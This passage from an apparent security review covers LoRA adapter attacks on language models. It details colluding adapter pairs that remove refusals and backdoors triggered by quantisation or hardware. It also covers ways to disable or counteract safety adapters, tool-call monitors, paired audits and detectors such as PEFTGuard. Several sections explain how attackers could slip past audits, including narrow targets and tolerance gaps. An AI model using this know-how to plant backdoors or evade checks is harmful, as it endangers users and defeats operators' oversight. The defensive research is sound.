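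Anthropic used its comparison to support replacing most manual approvals with automatic checks, so it had an interest in the result. Still, the decline during a session is consistent with people's tendency to pay less attention to repeated warnings. It also suggests that operators should ask for approval rarely, for example only when an agent contacts a new outside address. But under that rule, a malicious call to a familiar address would run without anyone being asked to approve it.

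Logging works even when the user is not paying attention. The harness should write the log, since the model's reply may leave out the malicious call. Each entry should include the tool, its inputs and the digest of the adapter that produced the call. In Origin's case, this would let an investigator find the outside address and identify the adapter even after someone had unloaded it. But the log would also contain a copy of the confidential data, so the operator would have to protect it.

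To stop a harmful transfer, a program has to check each call before the harness runs it. A log alone is not enough, because someone may read it days later or never. Pallakonda and colleagues tested a two-stage monitor in which a small classifier looks for dangerous calls and a language model then reads the conversation to judge whether the user's request justifies them.

The recommended version of the monitor caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, adding about half a second per call on average. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 legitimate calls a day would trigger about 17 false alarms. All the malicious calls used the same upload command, so the result shows that the monitor can recognise that command in many conversations, but not how well it would detect other payloads, such as a subtle flaw inside a code edit that the user requested.

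## Experiments in which harm appears only in the deployed configuration

Reviewers usually test an adapter by loading it alone onto the original base model and trying some inputs. This can catch the backdoors described so far if the inputs happen to include the trigger. Researchers have also built adapters that would pass this test on almost any input, because the harm depends on something else in the deployed system, such as a second adapter or a quantised base model. Operators may therefore deploy a configuration that no reviewer has tested.

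### Two adapters that remove refusals together

*Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) describes two adapters, one for writing in the style of Shakespeare and one for mathematics problems. Ding tested them on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3-8B and Gemma2-2B, three open models that normally refuse harmful requests. Each model answered the same requests with each adapter alone and with both adapters' changes added to its weights.

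The harmful requests came from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. The model Llama Guard 3 checked whether each answer broke safety rules, and HarmBench's own classifier checked whether it was harmful. On AdvBench, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 0% of requests when it used either adapter alone. When it used both, it complied with 100% according to Llama Guard 3 and 91.1% according to the HarmBench classifier. Llama3-8B reached 98.2% with both adapters. Gemma2-2B complied about as often as its base model with either adapter alone, and much more often with both.

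Compliance was lower on HarmBench, a harder collection, though it still rose mainly when both adapters were present. Ding suggests that compliance was higher on AdvBench because the adapters had been trained on other requests from that collection. The AdvBench rates may therefore overstate how often a model with both adapters would comply with the more varied requests of real users.

Once both adapters were loaded, the model stopped refusing harmful requests in general, and the requests needed no trigger phrase or other unusual wording.

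The adapters also looked normal in ordinary use. In every arrangement, the models refused only 0.4% to 3.0% of harmless prompts, and their scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. To check that each adapter did something useful, Ding measured its effect on Llama3-8B's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The style adapter reduced perplexity from 15.91 to 5.64 on Shakespearean text, and the mathematics adapter reduced it from 3.49 to 2.03 on mathematics problems. The adapters therefore learned what such texts look like, but perplexity does not measure whether the mathematics adapter helps the model solve more problems.

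The published examples contain some small clues. When asked how to make a sandwich, Llama3-8B answered in mock-Elizabethan English with the style adapter, but gave five plain steps with both adapters. A user who combined the adapters for the style might therefore have stopped using them together. With either adapter alone, the model answered every harmful request with the same one-line apology, whereas the base model's refusals mentioned the subject. A reviewer could notice this, but a short refusal is unlikely to worry anyone.

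Ding also combined each adapter with an unrelated coding adapter, and the models still refused. The effect therefore depended on this pair, and a victim would have to install both. Ding suggests that an attacker could publish them as companion tools or recommend in each one's description that users install the other. Spreading the attack over three adapters made each one look slightly safer, but adding a fourth helped little. Since fewer users would install a larger set, Ding considers two or three the best number for an attacker.

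These results come from adding the two adapters' weight changes at full strength. Ding found signs that the effect would survive small adjustments to the proportions, but a server that applied one of the adapters at a strength of 0.3, as in Predibase's example request, might not reproduce it. The results also may not hold for PEFT's "linear" method, which introduces cross-terms between the adapters.

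*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports a similar effect with whole models. Models that were safe separately gave harmful responses up to 85.4% of the time after merging. That is the highest rate across several model designs and merging methods, so typical rates may be lower. Still, the finding makes it less likely that the adapter result is peculiar to one set of tests.

### Whether anyone can test every combination

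A hub with 10,000 adapters can check each one separately with 10,000 tests. To check every pair, it would need

10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000

tests. There are also about 167 billion sets of three, and the number of sets of any size is 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Ding argues that hubs therefore cannot test all combinations before people use them, and that testing adapters one at a time will always leave room for this kind of attack.

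The argument that there are too many combinations to test is strong for larger sets of adapters but weaker for pairs. If each test took one minute, testing all 49,995,000 pairs of 10,000 adapters would take about 95 years on one GPU, or 35 days on a thousand. Many of those pairs could not be used together, because both adapters must fit the same base model. Liu and colleagues counted 1,909 adapters for Llama-2-7b, which form about 1.8 million pairs. Testing those would take 100 GPUs 13 days, and testing each new upload against the existing adapters would then take one GPU about 32 hours. Testing all of the roughly 1.2 billion sets of three would take the same 100 GPUs 22 years.

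One minute is a reasonable guess for this attack, because a pair that complies with nine requests in ten is almost certain to comply with at least one of ten harmful prompts. One minute would be far too short if the pair also required a trigger phrase, as some earlier attacks on merged models did.

An operator has far fewer combinations to test, because it needs to cover only those its own server can produce. If it approves 20 adapters, testing all 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs would take a little over three hours at the same speed. Allowing three adapters at once adds 1,140 sets and another 19 hours. The operator must enforce the limit, since 20 adapters can form more than a million combinations if a request may use any number of them. It must also test the combinations in the proportions that requests will use.

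Servers that apply one adapter per request, as vLLM does, do not combine adapters, and Ding found that each adapter left refusals intact when used alone. However, if someone has already merged an adapter into the base model, applying another could complete a harmful pair, so the operator should run its tests on the exact base model it serves.

The counting argument therefore matters most to hubs and to services that let customers, or an automatic selector, choose freely from a large catalogue. Even a hub can prioritise some pairs over others. If a user of Llama-2-7b picked two of the 1,909 adapters at random, the chance of picking a given harmful pair would be about one in 1.8 million, so an attacker has to steer people towards it. A hub could start by checking the combinations that adapter descriptions recommend. This would miss recommendations on forums or social media, but it would make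 the easiest form of the attack riskier for the attacker.

Testing combinations is worthwhile even without an attacker. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) reports that merging four ordinary adapters one after another into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70.7% to 60.3%, and its score on a coding test from 62.8% to 44.5%. Two other merging methods kept the mathematics score close to the original. When one of the four adapters was defective, the mathematics loss from simple merging roughly doubled, to 21.7 points. These tests measured skills rather than refusals, but they show that a bad result from a combination is not by itself evidence of an attack.

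### A moderation adapter that fails on a quantised base

An adapter can also become harmful without a second adapter. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, Li, Zhu and colleagues test the quantisation-triggered attack mentioned earlier, which they call QHijack-LoRA. Quantisation rounds the base model's weights, which changes them slightly, and the malicious adapter behaves differently depending on whether those changes are present. The attacker supplies only the adapter and does not alter the base model or the server.

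The main test used a moderation adapter for Llama-3.1-8B that labels messages as safe or unsafe so that another program can block the unsafe ones. The attacker wanted the adapter to label unsafe messages on one restricted subject, such as illegal drugs, as safe. On the full-precision base model, the malicious adapter labelled 7.33% of these messages as safe, the same share as the harmless adapter it imitated. On a base model quantised with NF4, a common 4-bit format, the malicious adapter labelled 70.67% as safe and the harmless one 7.67%.

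The effect varied widely with the quantisation method. The table gives the share of targeted unsafe messages that each adapter labelled as safe.

| Format of the base model | Harmless adapter | Malicious adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 7.33% | 7.33% |
| 8-bit, LLM.int8() | 6.67% | 12.20% |
| 4-bit, HQQ | 7.67% | 43.67% |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 9.00% | 47.67% |
| 4-bit, NF4 | 7.67% | 70.67% |
| 4-bit, RTN | 10.00% | 72.67% |
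| 4-bit, FP4 | 7.67% | 91.67% |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 6.67% | 94.00% |

A reviewer testing the adapters at full precision might even have preferred the malicious one. Its F1 score on ordinary messages was 91.24%, compared with 88.19% for the harmless adapter. Missed detections and false alarms both lower the F1 score.

Li, Zhu and colleagues repeated the test with two other adapters. One, for Mistral-7B, classified the tone of financial text, and the attacker wanted it to label negative items as neutral. The other, for Qwen3-4B, chose which function a program should call, and the attacker wanted it to replace one function with another. At full precision, the attacks succeeded on 1.33% of the targeted financial items and 0% of the targeted function requests. Across five 4-bit quantization methods (NF4, FP4, RTN, AWQ and GPTQ), they succeeded on 94% to 100% of the financial items and 88% to 98% of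 the function requests. The wrong function call was still correctly formatted, so a harness that checked only the format would have run it.

The function-calling adapter was less selective under RTN, where it also chose the attacker's function for 14% of requests outside the target, compared with 0.4% for the harmless adapter. An operator might notice that many mistakes in normal use, though perhaps without suspecting an attack.

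An attacker who publishes an adapter cannot know which method each victim will use to quantise the base model, or which settings, such as how many weights share a scale. With settings that the attacker had not prepared for, the moderation attack still succeeded about 94% of the time under AWQ, but only 32% to 46% under RTN and 25% to 53% under GPTQ. Even at the lowest of these rates, about three times as many prohibited messages as usual would get through.

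The attack was weakest under 8-bit quantisation. Its success rates were 12.20% for moderation, 15.67% for financial text and 12.05% for function calls, compared with 6.67%, 0.33% and 0% for the harmless adapters. This is probably because 8-bit storage changes the weights less, so there is less change to trigger the adapter's harmful behaviour. Quantisation can also remove a backdoor, as happened in one 8-bit version of Origin's merged model.

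Merging the adapter into the base before quantising also reduced the effect, but much less reliably. The average success rate across the five main 4-bit methods fell from 75.34% to 53.80% for moderation, from 98.53% to 42.73% for financial text and from 94.40% to 62.56% for function calls. Merging cut the function-calling attack's success rate to 1.60% with AWQ, but the rate was still 98.40% with RTN.

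*AGENTQ* (2026) describes a related attack on models that call tools. Its success rate is zero at full precision, and it becomes active only after quantisation. Together with the function-calling results, this suggests that an agent's operator cannot rely on tests of the original model, even if those tests cover the agent's tools.

### How a paired audit works

An operator has one advantage over the attacker, since it knows which configuration it will use. Li, Zhu and colleagues propose a test, called a paired audit, that compares an adapter's decisions in that configuration with its decisions on the full-precision base:

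1. Collect test inputs with known correct answers, and group them by answer, such as "safe" and "unsafe".
2. Run every input with the adapter on the full-precision base, then run the same inputs with the adapter on the base that the server will use. Keep the prompts identical and turn off random variation in the output.
3. In each group, count the decisions that were right in the first run and wrong in the second. An unreadable answer counts as wrong.
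4. Divide that count by the number of inputs in the group.
5. Reject the adapter for this configuration if the result for any group is above a tolerance set in advance.

Quantisation can correct some of an adapter's errors while introducing others. The adapter's overall accuracy might then hardly change, but the corrections do not cancel out the new mistakes.

Suppose an operator tests the moderation adapter with 300 unsafe messages on the targeted subject. At the rates above, the malicious adapter would label 22 of them as safe at full precision and 212 under NF4. At most 22 of the 212 mistakes would also occur at full precision, so at least 190 decisions would change from right to wrong. That is 63.3% of the messages, far above the 12.5% tolerance that Li, Zhu and colleagues used for moderation, so the operator would reject the adapter.

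The harmless adapter would label 22 messages as safe in the first run and 23 in the second. Even if all 23 were new mistakes, they would be only 7.7% of the group, and the operator would accept the adapter.

The audit must tolerate some changes in decisions, because quantisation also changes the decisions of models that have not been tampered with. Burnaev (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, tested 66 quantised versions of four language models and found that quantisation alone could weaken their safety behaviour. No quantisation method was consistently the safest. Failing the audit therefore does not prove that an adapter's publisher was malicious, but the operator has good reason not to deploy the adapter either way.

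Li, Zhu and colleagues tested the audit on their three malicious adapters and the three harmless originals under the five main 4-bit methods, which gave 15 cases. They repeated each audit with 100 batches of test inputs, using 60 inputs per group. The audit rejected the malicious adapter in all 100 batches in 14 cases and in 99 batches in the other, moderation under GPTQ. Its only false rejections were under AWQ, where it rejected the harmless financial adapter in 4% of batches and the harmless function-calling adapter in 1%.

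These are good results, but they come from only six adapters. Repeating the test with new inputs shows that the outcome did not depend on a lucky choice of questions. The repeat gives little information about how often the audit would reject other benign adapters or catch a malicious adapter designed to evade it.

### What a paired audit can miss

The audit can detect a change only on the inputs it tests. If the moderation attack targets messages about drugs and the unsafe test messages all concern violence or fraud, the adapter will behave normally in both runs and pass. Li, Zhu and colleagues did not test this case, but the outcome follows from the rule for rejecting an adapter.

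An audit that includes only a few messages on the targeted subject may still miss the attack. With 60 unsafe messages and a tolerance of 12.5%, the audit rejects an adapter after eight new mistakes. If the adapter gets 63.3% of decisions on the targeted subject wrong, the audit would need about 13 messages on that subject to produce eight mistakes. With only five, the attack could cause at most five mistakes, and the adapter would pass unless it also made errors on other subjects.

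An operator can reduce this problem by grouping the inputs more finely. A moderation service usually has a list of prohibited subjects, and each could have its own group. Three new mistakes among five drug-related messages would then give that group a rate of 60%. But small groups produce more false alarms, since one ordinary mistake among five messages gives a rate of 20%. The operator would therefore need more test inputs.

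An attacker could respond by choosing a narrower target, such as one drug or one company. The function-calling audit covered only the eight most frequent suitable functions, so it had no group for detecting an attack on a rarely used one. Narrow targets limit the damage in most services, but a rarely used function can still be dangerous, for example if it deletes an account.

A high tolerance can also let an attack pass the audit. Li, Zhu and colleagues allowed new mistakes on up to 50% of each group for the financial and function-calling adapters. With that tolerance, the audit still caught attacks that succeeded at least 88% of the time. But the financial attack was weaker in several other settings, succeeding on 44% of targeted items with GGUF and 40% with AutoRound, both popular 4-bit formats. The audit could accept an adapter in those settings even though it mislabelled four in ten negative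 items. The moderation attack's 12.20% success rate under 8-bit quantisation is also just below the 12.5% tolerance.

The audit also does not count mistakes that appear in both runs. For comparison, Li, Zhu and colleagues built a malicious moderation adapter that did not depend on quantisation. It passed 94% of targeted unsafe messages both at full precision and under every 4-bit method. A paired audit would find almost no new mistakes, but an ordinary accuracy test on the same messages would expose the adapter. The operator therefore needs both tests, and neither is likely to find a backdoor triggered by a particular phrase.

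An operator can usually discard an adapter that fails, and may be able to repair one that has no substitute. Li, Zhu and colleagues trained the malicious adapters further on up to 256 trusted examples with the quantised base in place. This reduced the moderation attack's average success rate from 75.34% to 5.93% and had little effect on ordinary accuracy. Halving the moderation adapter's strength instead, with no new training, reduced the rate to 10.27%. Halving the financial adapter's strength lowered its F1 score on ordinary items from 87.47% to 65.70%, and 29.73% of the attacks still succeeded. Deleting the smallest 30% of the numbers in each adapter's matrices left most of the attacks intact.

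### Harm that depends on the hardware

Two machines can produce slightly different results from identical weights. Computers round numbers after each step of a calculation, and different processors may add the same numbers in different orders. Suppose a processor keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and it gets 100 again after adding the second 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which it rounds to 101.

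Numerical differences between machines are normally too small to matter, but an attacker can use them as a trigger. Eisenbarth (2026) demonstrated this in *FloatDoor* with two adapters for Qwen3-4B. One enlarges the differences, and the other produces harmful output when it detects the pattern of the chosen machine. The targets included NVIDIA GPUs, Google's AI chips and processors from Amazon and Alibaba. In one test, the model wrote code with exploitable security flaws on the chosen type of machine, while its general performance stayed largely intact. A server that applies only one adapter per request could not use the pair as published, but an attacker might be able to combine them into one file first.

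*Weight2Shell* (2026), from the security company CertiK, describes a demonstration in which the same model weights stayed harmless on an NVIDIA GPU but ran a command on a Mac with an Apple processor. CertiK advises operators to test a model on the hardware where it will run.

A paired audit could use the same method, with the first run on the reviewer's machine and the second on the production server. To test a combination of adapters, the operator could give the model harmful requests with each adapter alone and then with both, and count the refusals that turned into compliance. For Ding's pair on Qwen2.5-7B, that count would be at least 91.1% of the AdvBench requests.

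The number of tests grows with the number of configurations. An operator with 20 adapters, two quantised versions of the base model and two types of GPU has 80 cases to test if its server applies one adapter per request. If the server can also combine any two adapters, there are another 760 cases. The operator would have to repeat the relevant tests whenever it replaced an adapter, changed the quantisation settings or moved to new hardware.

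## What happens when a safety adapter is removed, replaced or overridden

If a system's protection comes from an adapter, an attacker may only need to remove that protection, rather than add harmful behaviour as in the attacks described so far.

Safety adapters come in two kinds. A refusal adapter makes the model that talks to users more likely to decline harmful requests. A moderation adapter turns the base model into a classifier that labels messages safe or unsafe, and another program has to act on the label.

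### An adapter that strengthens refusals

In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) describe a refusal adapter that developers can reuse on many fine-tuned versions of a model. They copy a model that refuses harmful requests and slightly weaken the copy's refusals. Then they train an adapter on the weakened copy until the copy responds to harmful requests much as the original does. They keep only the adapter's changes to layers that respond more strongly to harmful text than to harmless text.

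To protect a model that someone has fine-tuned for a task, they add the safety changes to its weights:

W + ΔW(task) + α ΔW(safety)

The number α sets the adapter's strength in each layer, and a few safety examples are enough to adjust it. As long as the server applies this kind of adapter, it affects every answer, with no extra step needed for each request.

### Adapters that turn the base model into a moderator

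NVIDIA's *Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2*, which used to have NemoGuard in its name, is a rank-16 adapter that makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a content moderator. An application copies the user's message into a fixed template that lists 23 categories of unsafe content and sends it to the moderator, which returns a short structured verdict. For a message asking for a plan to traffic drugs, the verdict is "unsafe", with controlled substances and criminal planning as the categories. The application can check the main model's reply in the same way before showing it to the user.

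NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B ContentSafety NIM* documentation describes the moderator as a microservice, a small program that other programs call over a network. Developers can also download the adapter and attach it to the base model themselves.

IBM's moderation adapters can share a model with the rest of the application. Guardian Core, one of four adapters in the *Granite Guardian Library*, checks whether a prompt or response meets a stated criterion, such as harm, and outputs yes or no. IBM Research's *Building AI more like software* promotes the library as a way to run safety checks without a separate moderation model. IBM's Granite Switch toolkit packs a base model and its adapters into a single file.

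According to *Granite Switch 4.1 3B Preview*, a copy of IBM's model card posted by antonpuz, an application selects an adapter by passing its name with the request. This inserts a special token into the text, and the model applies that adapter's weights from the token onwards. If the request names no adapter, the base model answers as usual. An application that uses Guardian Core therefore calls the same model twice, once to check the message and once to answer it. IBM's sample code compares Guardian Core's score with 0.5 and prints either "Risk detected" or "Safe".

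The special token is part of the text, so an operator should make sure that users cannot switch adapters by typing one. The model card does not discuss this.

### When the safety adapter is not selected

Some servers can leave out a safety adapter even when there is no attacker. vLLM allows only one adapter per prompt, so a request that names a task adapter cannot also use a separate refusal adapter. An operator could merge the refusal adapter into the base model first. *LoRI* (2025) instead trains an adapter on safety data and then further on each task, so that one adapter covers both.

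llama.cpp, another program for running language models, lets a request list several adapters with a strength for each. According to *server : allow using LoRA adapters per-request*, the software change that introduced this option, any adapter missing from the list gets a strength of zero. If callers control the list, they can turn off the safety adapter by leaving it out.

A server can also ignore a request for an adapter. Modular says that its serving program, MAX, has adapters turned off by default and ignores any adapter settings in a request while they are off. An application could request its safety adapter every time and still get answers from the unprotected base model.

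A missing moderation adapter can be just as hard to notice. NVIDIA's template specifies the format of the verdict, so without the adapter the plain Llama model might still return a correctly formatted verdict, though probably a less accurate one. IBM Research reports a balanced accuracy of 84% for a related adapter, which checks whether a response follows instructions. The same base model, prompted to do the job without the adapter, scored 51%, and guessing between yes and no would score 50%. An application that lost this adapter would still receive answers, but they would be little better than guesses.

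### When another file takes its place

An intruder who can replace an adapter without changing its name could install a moderation adapter that labels everything safe. The file could be small. NVIDIA (2025) released a moderator whose adapter has rank 8 and changes only the query and value matrices. This adapter has about 3.4 million parameters, or 0.04% of the model's weights, and would fit in a file of about 7 MB.

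An operator could catch a crude replacement by regularly sending the moderator messages that it should label unsafe. A selective replacement, such as QHijack-LoRA, would pass unless the test messages covered the subject the attacker chose.

Operators can also install the wrong file by mistake. *Audit Before You Merge* reports a check of 80 randomly chosen public adapters, 40 for each of two base model families, in which only six passed. Of the adapters that loaded, 66% were made for a different base model than the one the researchers had specified, and another 18% had weights close to zero, so they could change the model very little.

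Many of the mismatched adapters would work on the right base model, such as an earlier version of the same model. But loading successfully is weak evidence that an adapter works, so an operator who upgrades the base model and keeps the old safety adapter could lose some or all of its protection without seeing an error.

### When a second adapter counteracts it

A loaded, intact safety adapter can still fail because another adapter pushes the model in the opposite direction. As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose a model gives each harmful request a refusal score and refuses if the score is above zero. If the base model contributes −0.2, the safety adapter +1.0 and a task adapter −0.9, the score is −0.1 and the model does not refuse.

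| What the server applies | Refusal score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.2 | Complies |
| Base model and safety adapter | −0.2 + 1.0 = 0.8 | Refuses |
| Base model and task adapter | −0.2 − 0.9 = −1.1 | Complies |
| Base model and both adapters | −0.2 + 1.0 − 0.9 = −0.1 | Complies |

The safety adapter works when the operator tests it alone, and its digest matches the approved file. Testing the task adapter alone reveals little, because the base model already complied with harmful requests without it. The problem appears only when the operator tests both adapters together.

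Raising the safety adapter's strength to 1.2 would bring the total to +0.1, and the model would refuse again. The increase could also make it refuse more requests that are harmless. Real adapters' effects don't simply add up like this, so an operator has to measure the combined effect.

The publisher of the task adapter may not have intended to weaken refusals, but some adapters are designed to do so. *Palette* (2026) describes adapters that relax refusals on particular subjects for authorised users and that operators can combine by adding them together.

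Moderation models are vulnerable to added adapters too. *guard-lora-t1c-mlp*, an adapter published by Jha, caused the small moderation model Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B to lose one of its output classes. An application that relied on that class to block messages would stop receiving it, although the remaining verdicts could look normal.

### Experiments on combining safety and task adapters

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can undo safety training. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data could weaken a model's refusals, and Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to remove the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B. More recent experiments have tested whether a second adapter can restore the safety behavior that fine-tuning removes.

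*Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters* (Gudipudi, Vipparla and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to the toy example. The researchers trained a task adapter for Llama-2-7B-chat on 30 examples that told the model to be absolutely obedient, and a safety adapter on a similarly small set of harmful prompts paired with refusals. They combined the two adapters in different proportions, sent the model harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate each response from 1 to 5 for harm.

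| Strength of safety adapter | Strength of task adapter | Responses with the worst harm rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 44.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 44.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 40.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 32.9% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.0% |

The strengths of the two adapters always added up to one, so part of the improvement may have come from weakening the harmful adapter. The experiment cannot separate that effect from the safety adapter's own.

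The last two rows show that someone who could change the server's strength settings from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.3 and 0.7 would raise the rate from 2.0% to 32.9% without altering either adapter file. An operator therefore has to protect the strengths as well as the adapters.

At the stronger setting of 0.4, the model also refused too many harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Gudipudi and colleagues considered 0.3 a better balance, but at that setting almost a third of the responses to harmful requests still received the worst rating.

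### How much safety an ordinary adapter removes

Estimates of how much harmless fine-tuning weakens a model's safety vary widely. *Skin-Deep* (2026) reports the share of harmful requests that seven models complied with before and after LoRA training on harmless examples. Qwen-2.5-7B complied with none before training, 4% after training on five examples and 100% after ten. After training on 200 examples, six of the models complied with every request and the seventh, Gemma-2-9B, with 68%. One of the six, Mistral-7B, had already complied with 84% before training.

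Wang and colleagues found a much smaller effect, although they fine-tuned on 9,000 examples per task. Across five models and four tasks, the average attack success rate (here, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer) rose from 32.21% to 39.91%. The change varied widely, from a rise of about 41% to 60% when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B to classify news articles to a fall of about 37% to 34% when they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to answer yes-or-no questions.

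The two studies used different training data and different tests, so their rates are not comparable. Together they suggest that an operator can't predict the loss from the number of training examples or from how harmless the data looks. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* also reports that a defence designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks at another.

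A model's safety can be repaired after fine-tuning, but not completely. *SafeGene*'s adapter lowered the average attack success rate from 39.91% to 28.44%, slightly below the rate before fine-tuning, and left task accuracy almost unchanged. The reduction ranged from about 4 percentage points for Llama-3-8B to about 22 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. *SaLoRA* (2025) tested earlier repair methods on four models and found that none fully restored the models' original safety.

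Wang and colleagues tested whether an operator who often swaps task adapters can use one safety adapter for all of them without adjustment. On Qwen2.5-7B, with every layer's strength left at 1, the average attack success rate on one collection of harmful requests was about 36%, compared with 34.58% after adjustment and 49.58% with no safety adapter. The safety adapter therefore kept most of its benefit without adjustment, at least for these four tasks.

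The direction of change is more reliable than the absolute rates. Wang and colleagues used one model to judge the answers in their main tests and a second to check a sample of the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first model's ratings put the attack success rate at about 43% without the adapter and 32% with it. The second model rated 80 of 2,400 attacks as successful without the adapter (3.3%) and 11 with it (0.5%). Both sets of ratings showed an improvement, but the success rates differed more than tenfold between the two judges.

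All these tests used single requests in plain text. Wang and colleagues did not test longer conversations, other languages or agents with tools, so a refusal adapter that does well on them might not stop an agent from carrying out a harmful task in several innocent-looking steps.

### Why a safety adapter may not stop a backdoor

In *LoRATK*, Liu and colleagues tested their backdoors against Gudipudi and colleagues' method. They merged a safety adapter meant to reduce toxic answers into adapters that already combined a useful task with a backdoor. The backdoors remained about as effective as before.

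Liu and colleagues suggest that the method works better against visible harmful behaviour, such as toxicity, than against hidden behaviour. This makes sense for two of their three backdoors, which insulted the user or refused an ordinary request. A safety adapter learns from examples of harmful prompts and refusals, and an ordinary question containing a trigger does not resemble those prompts. Training a model to refuse more would also not correct a backdoor that causes refusals. It is harder to explain why the method did not help more against the third backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests.

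The result means that an operator should not rely on a safety adapter to make an untrusted task adapter safe. It is not a criticism of the work by Gudipudi and colleagues, who never presented their method as a defence against backdoors.

### The lack of evidence from deployed systems

There appears to be no public report of anyone disabling, replacing or counteracting a safety adapter in a deployed system. The software documentation shows that callers can leave out adapters, and the experiments show that combining adapters can weaken refusals. Neither shows how many operators depend on a safety adapter or whether attackers have tried to interfere with one.

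NVIDIA's moderator had 1,563 downloads in one month and IBM's Guardian Library had 290, but these counts don't show how many applications depend on the adapters or what those applications do when the moderator is missing.

Tampering with a safety adapter could be hard to recognise. If a model answered a harmful request because its safety adapter was missing, an investigator might mistake the failure for an ordinary jailbreak, in which a user talks a model into breaking its rules. The investigator could tell the difference from the operator's logs only if they recorded which adapters were used for that request and at what strengths.

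### Who can switch off each kind of protection

An operator can train safety into the base model, make the server apply a safety adapter to every request, or use a separate moderation model. These designs differ in who can disable them and what happens when they fail. A system fails closed if it blocks requests when its protection stops working, and fails open if it lets them through.

| Design | Who can switch it off | Are requests blocked when it fails? |
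|---|---|---|
| Safety trained into the base model | Anyone who can change the base weights or apply an adapter that weakens refusals | No, the model simply answers |
| Mandatory safety adapter | Anyone who can change the server's rule, the adapter's file or its strength | Yes if the server rejects requests when the adapter is missing or altered, but not if another adapter counteracts it |
| Separate moderation model | Anyone who can change the moderator or the program that calls it | Only if the calling program blocks requests when it gets no valid verdict, and a wrong "safe" verdict still lets a request through |

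If safety is trained into the base model, a caller cannot avoid it by requesting that model without an adapter. This offers less protection on a server that accepts adapters from strangers, because any of those adapters might weaken the model's refusals. Some operators use base models without safety training. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) considers a base model that never learned to refuse, so its safety depends entirely on the adapter.

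A mandatory adapter works only if callers cannot change or disable it. The operator could have a gateway remove any adapter settings from incoming requests and add the approved ones. The server would then have to confirm that it had loaded the right file, at the right strength, before answering. The programs described above generally treat adapters as optional, so the operator would probably have to build these checks. The operator would also have to test the safety adapter with every task adapter it allows.

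If a task adapter removes the main model's refusals, a separate moderator model can still reject the request or the answer. Traefik, which makes gateway software, documents a setup in which the gateway calls Granite Guardian, a moderator running on its own server. Application developers then cannot forget the check, as long as the main model can be reached only through the gateway. A second model adds to running costs and can make mistakes. NVIDIA warns that a cleverly written prompt can lead its moderator to label unsafe content as safe.

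The separation is weaker if the moderator is an adapter on the same server as the main model. An intruder who could load and replace adapters there might disable the moderator and weaken the main model's refusals at the same time. Keeping the moderator on a separate server with its own credentials would force the intruder to break into both servers.

Failing closed also has a drawback, because if every request needs a verdict, an intruder can stop the whole service by unloading the moderation adapter. For a public chatbot, an hour of refused requests may be better than an hour without moderation. A hospital that uses a model to summarise urgent notes might decide differently, and could send the affected requests to staff instead.

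## Tests of methods for detecting backdoored adapters

One of the two main ways an operator can check an adapter for a backdoor is with a weight-based detector, which searches the adapter's weights for patterns that backdoor training tends to leave. It doesn't run the model, so nobody has to guess the trigger. But it usually must be trained on other adapters for the same base model that are already known to be clean or backdoored. It outputs a score or label for the whole adapter, usually with no indication of what the backdoor does.

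A behavioural detector loads the adapter onto the right base model and sends the model test inputs, called probes. It needs few known examples of backdoored adapters, but some probes have to resemble the trigger, and someone has to decide which answers count as suspicious. The detector shows which inputs changed the model's behaviour, so a reviewer can repeat the test. The malware scanners on public hubs look for harmful code and don't run these tests.

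### PEFTGuard and unfamiliar attacks

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that examines an adapter's weights, and a collection of 13,300 benign and backdoored adapters built to train and test it. The collection covers seven language models and five ways of training adapters. The triggers include rare words, a fixed sentence, an unusual sentence structure and a biblical writing style.

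PEFTGuard computes the full weight change, BA, for the query and value matrices in every layer. For Llama-2-7B, this gives 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or just over a billion numbers. A small neural network takes all of these numbers as input and classifies the adapter as "benign" or "backdoored". Sun and colleagues trained the network on labelled adapters and kept a fifth of the collection for testing.

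PEFTGuard correctly classified 98.3% to 100% of the test adapters for Llama-2-7B in each of 11 combinations of dataset and attack. In each case, its training data included other adapters with the same kind of backdoor.

The results were much worse for unfamiliar attacks. Sun and colleagues trained the detector on one of four attacks and tested it on each of the other three, which gave 12 pairings. Accuracy was exactly 50%, no better than guessing, in six of them and below 65% in another five. It reached 95% in only one, where a detector trained on unusual sentence structures was tested on the biblical style.

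Some of these failures came from a badly placed threshold. A detector gives each adapter a score and flags those above a threshold. AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In one pairing with 64% accuracy, the AUC was 0.965. The scores separated backdoored from benign adapters well, but the threshold was wrong for the new attack, and a defender would need examples of that attack to correct it.

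Training on three attacks and averaging several versions of the detector raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%. If half of the test adapters are benign, a detector with 90% accuracy could still flag up to one benign adapter in five.

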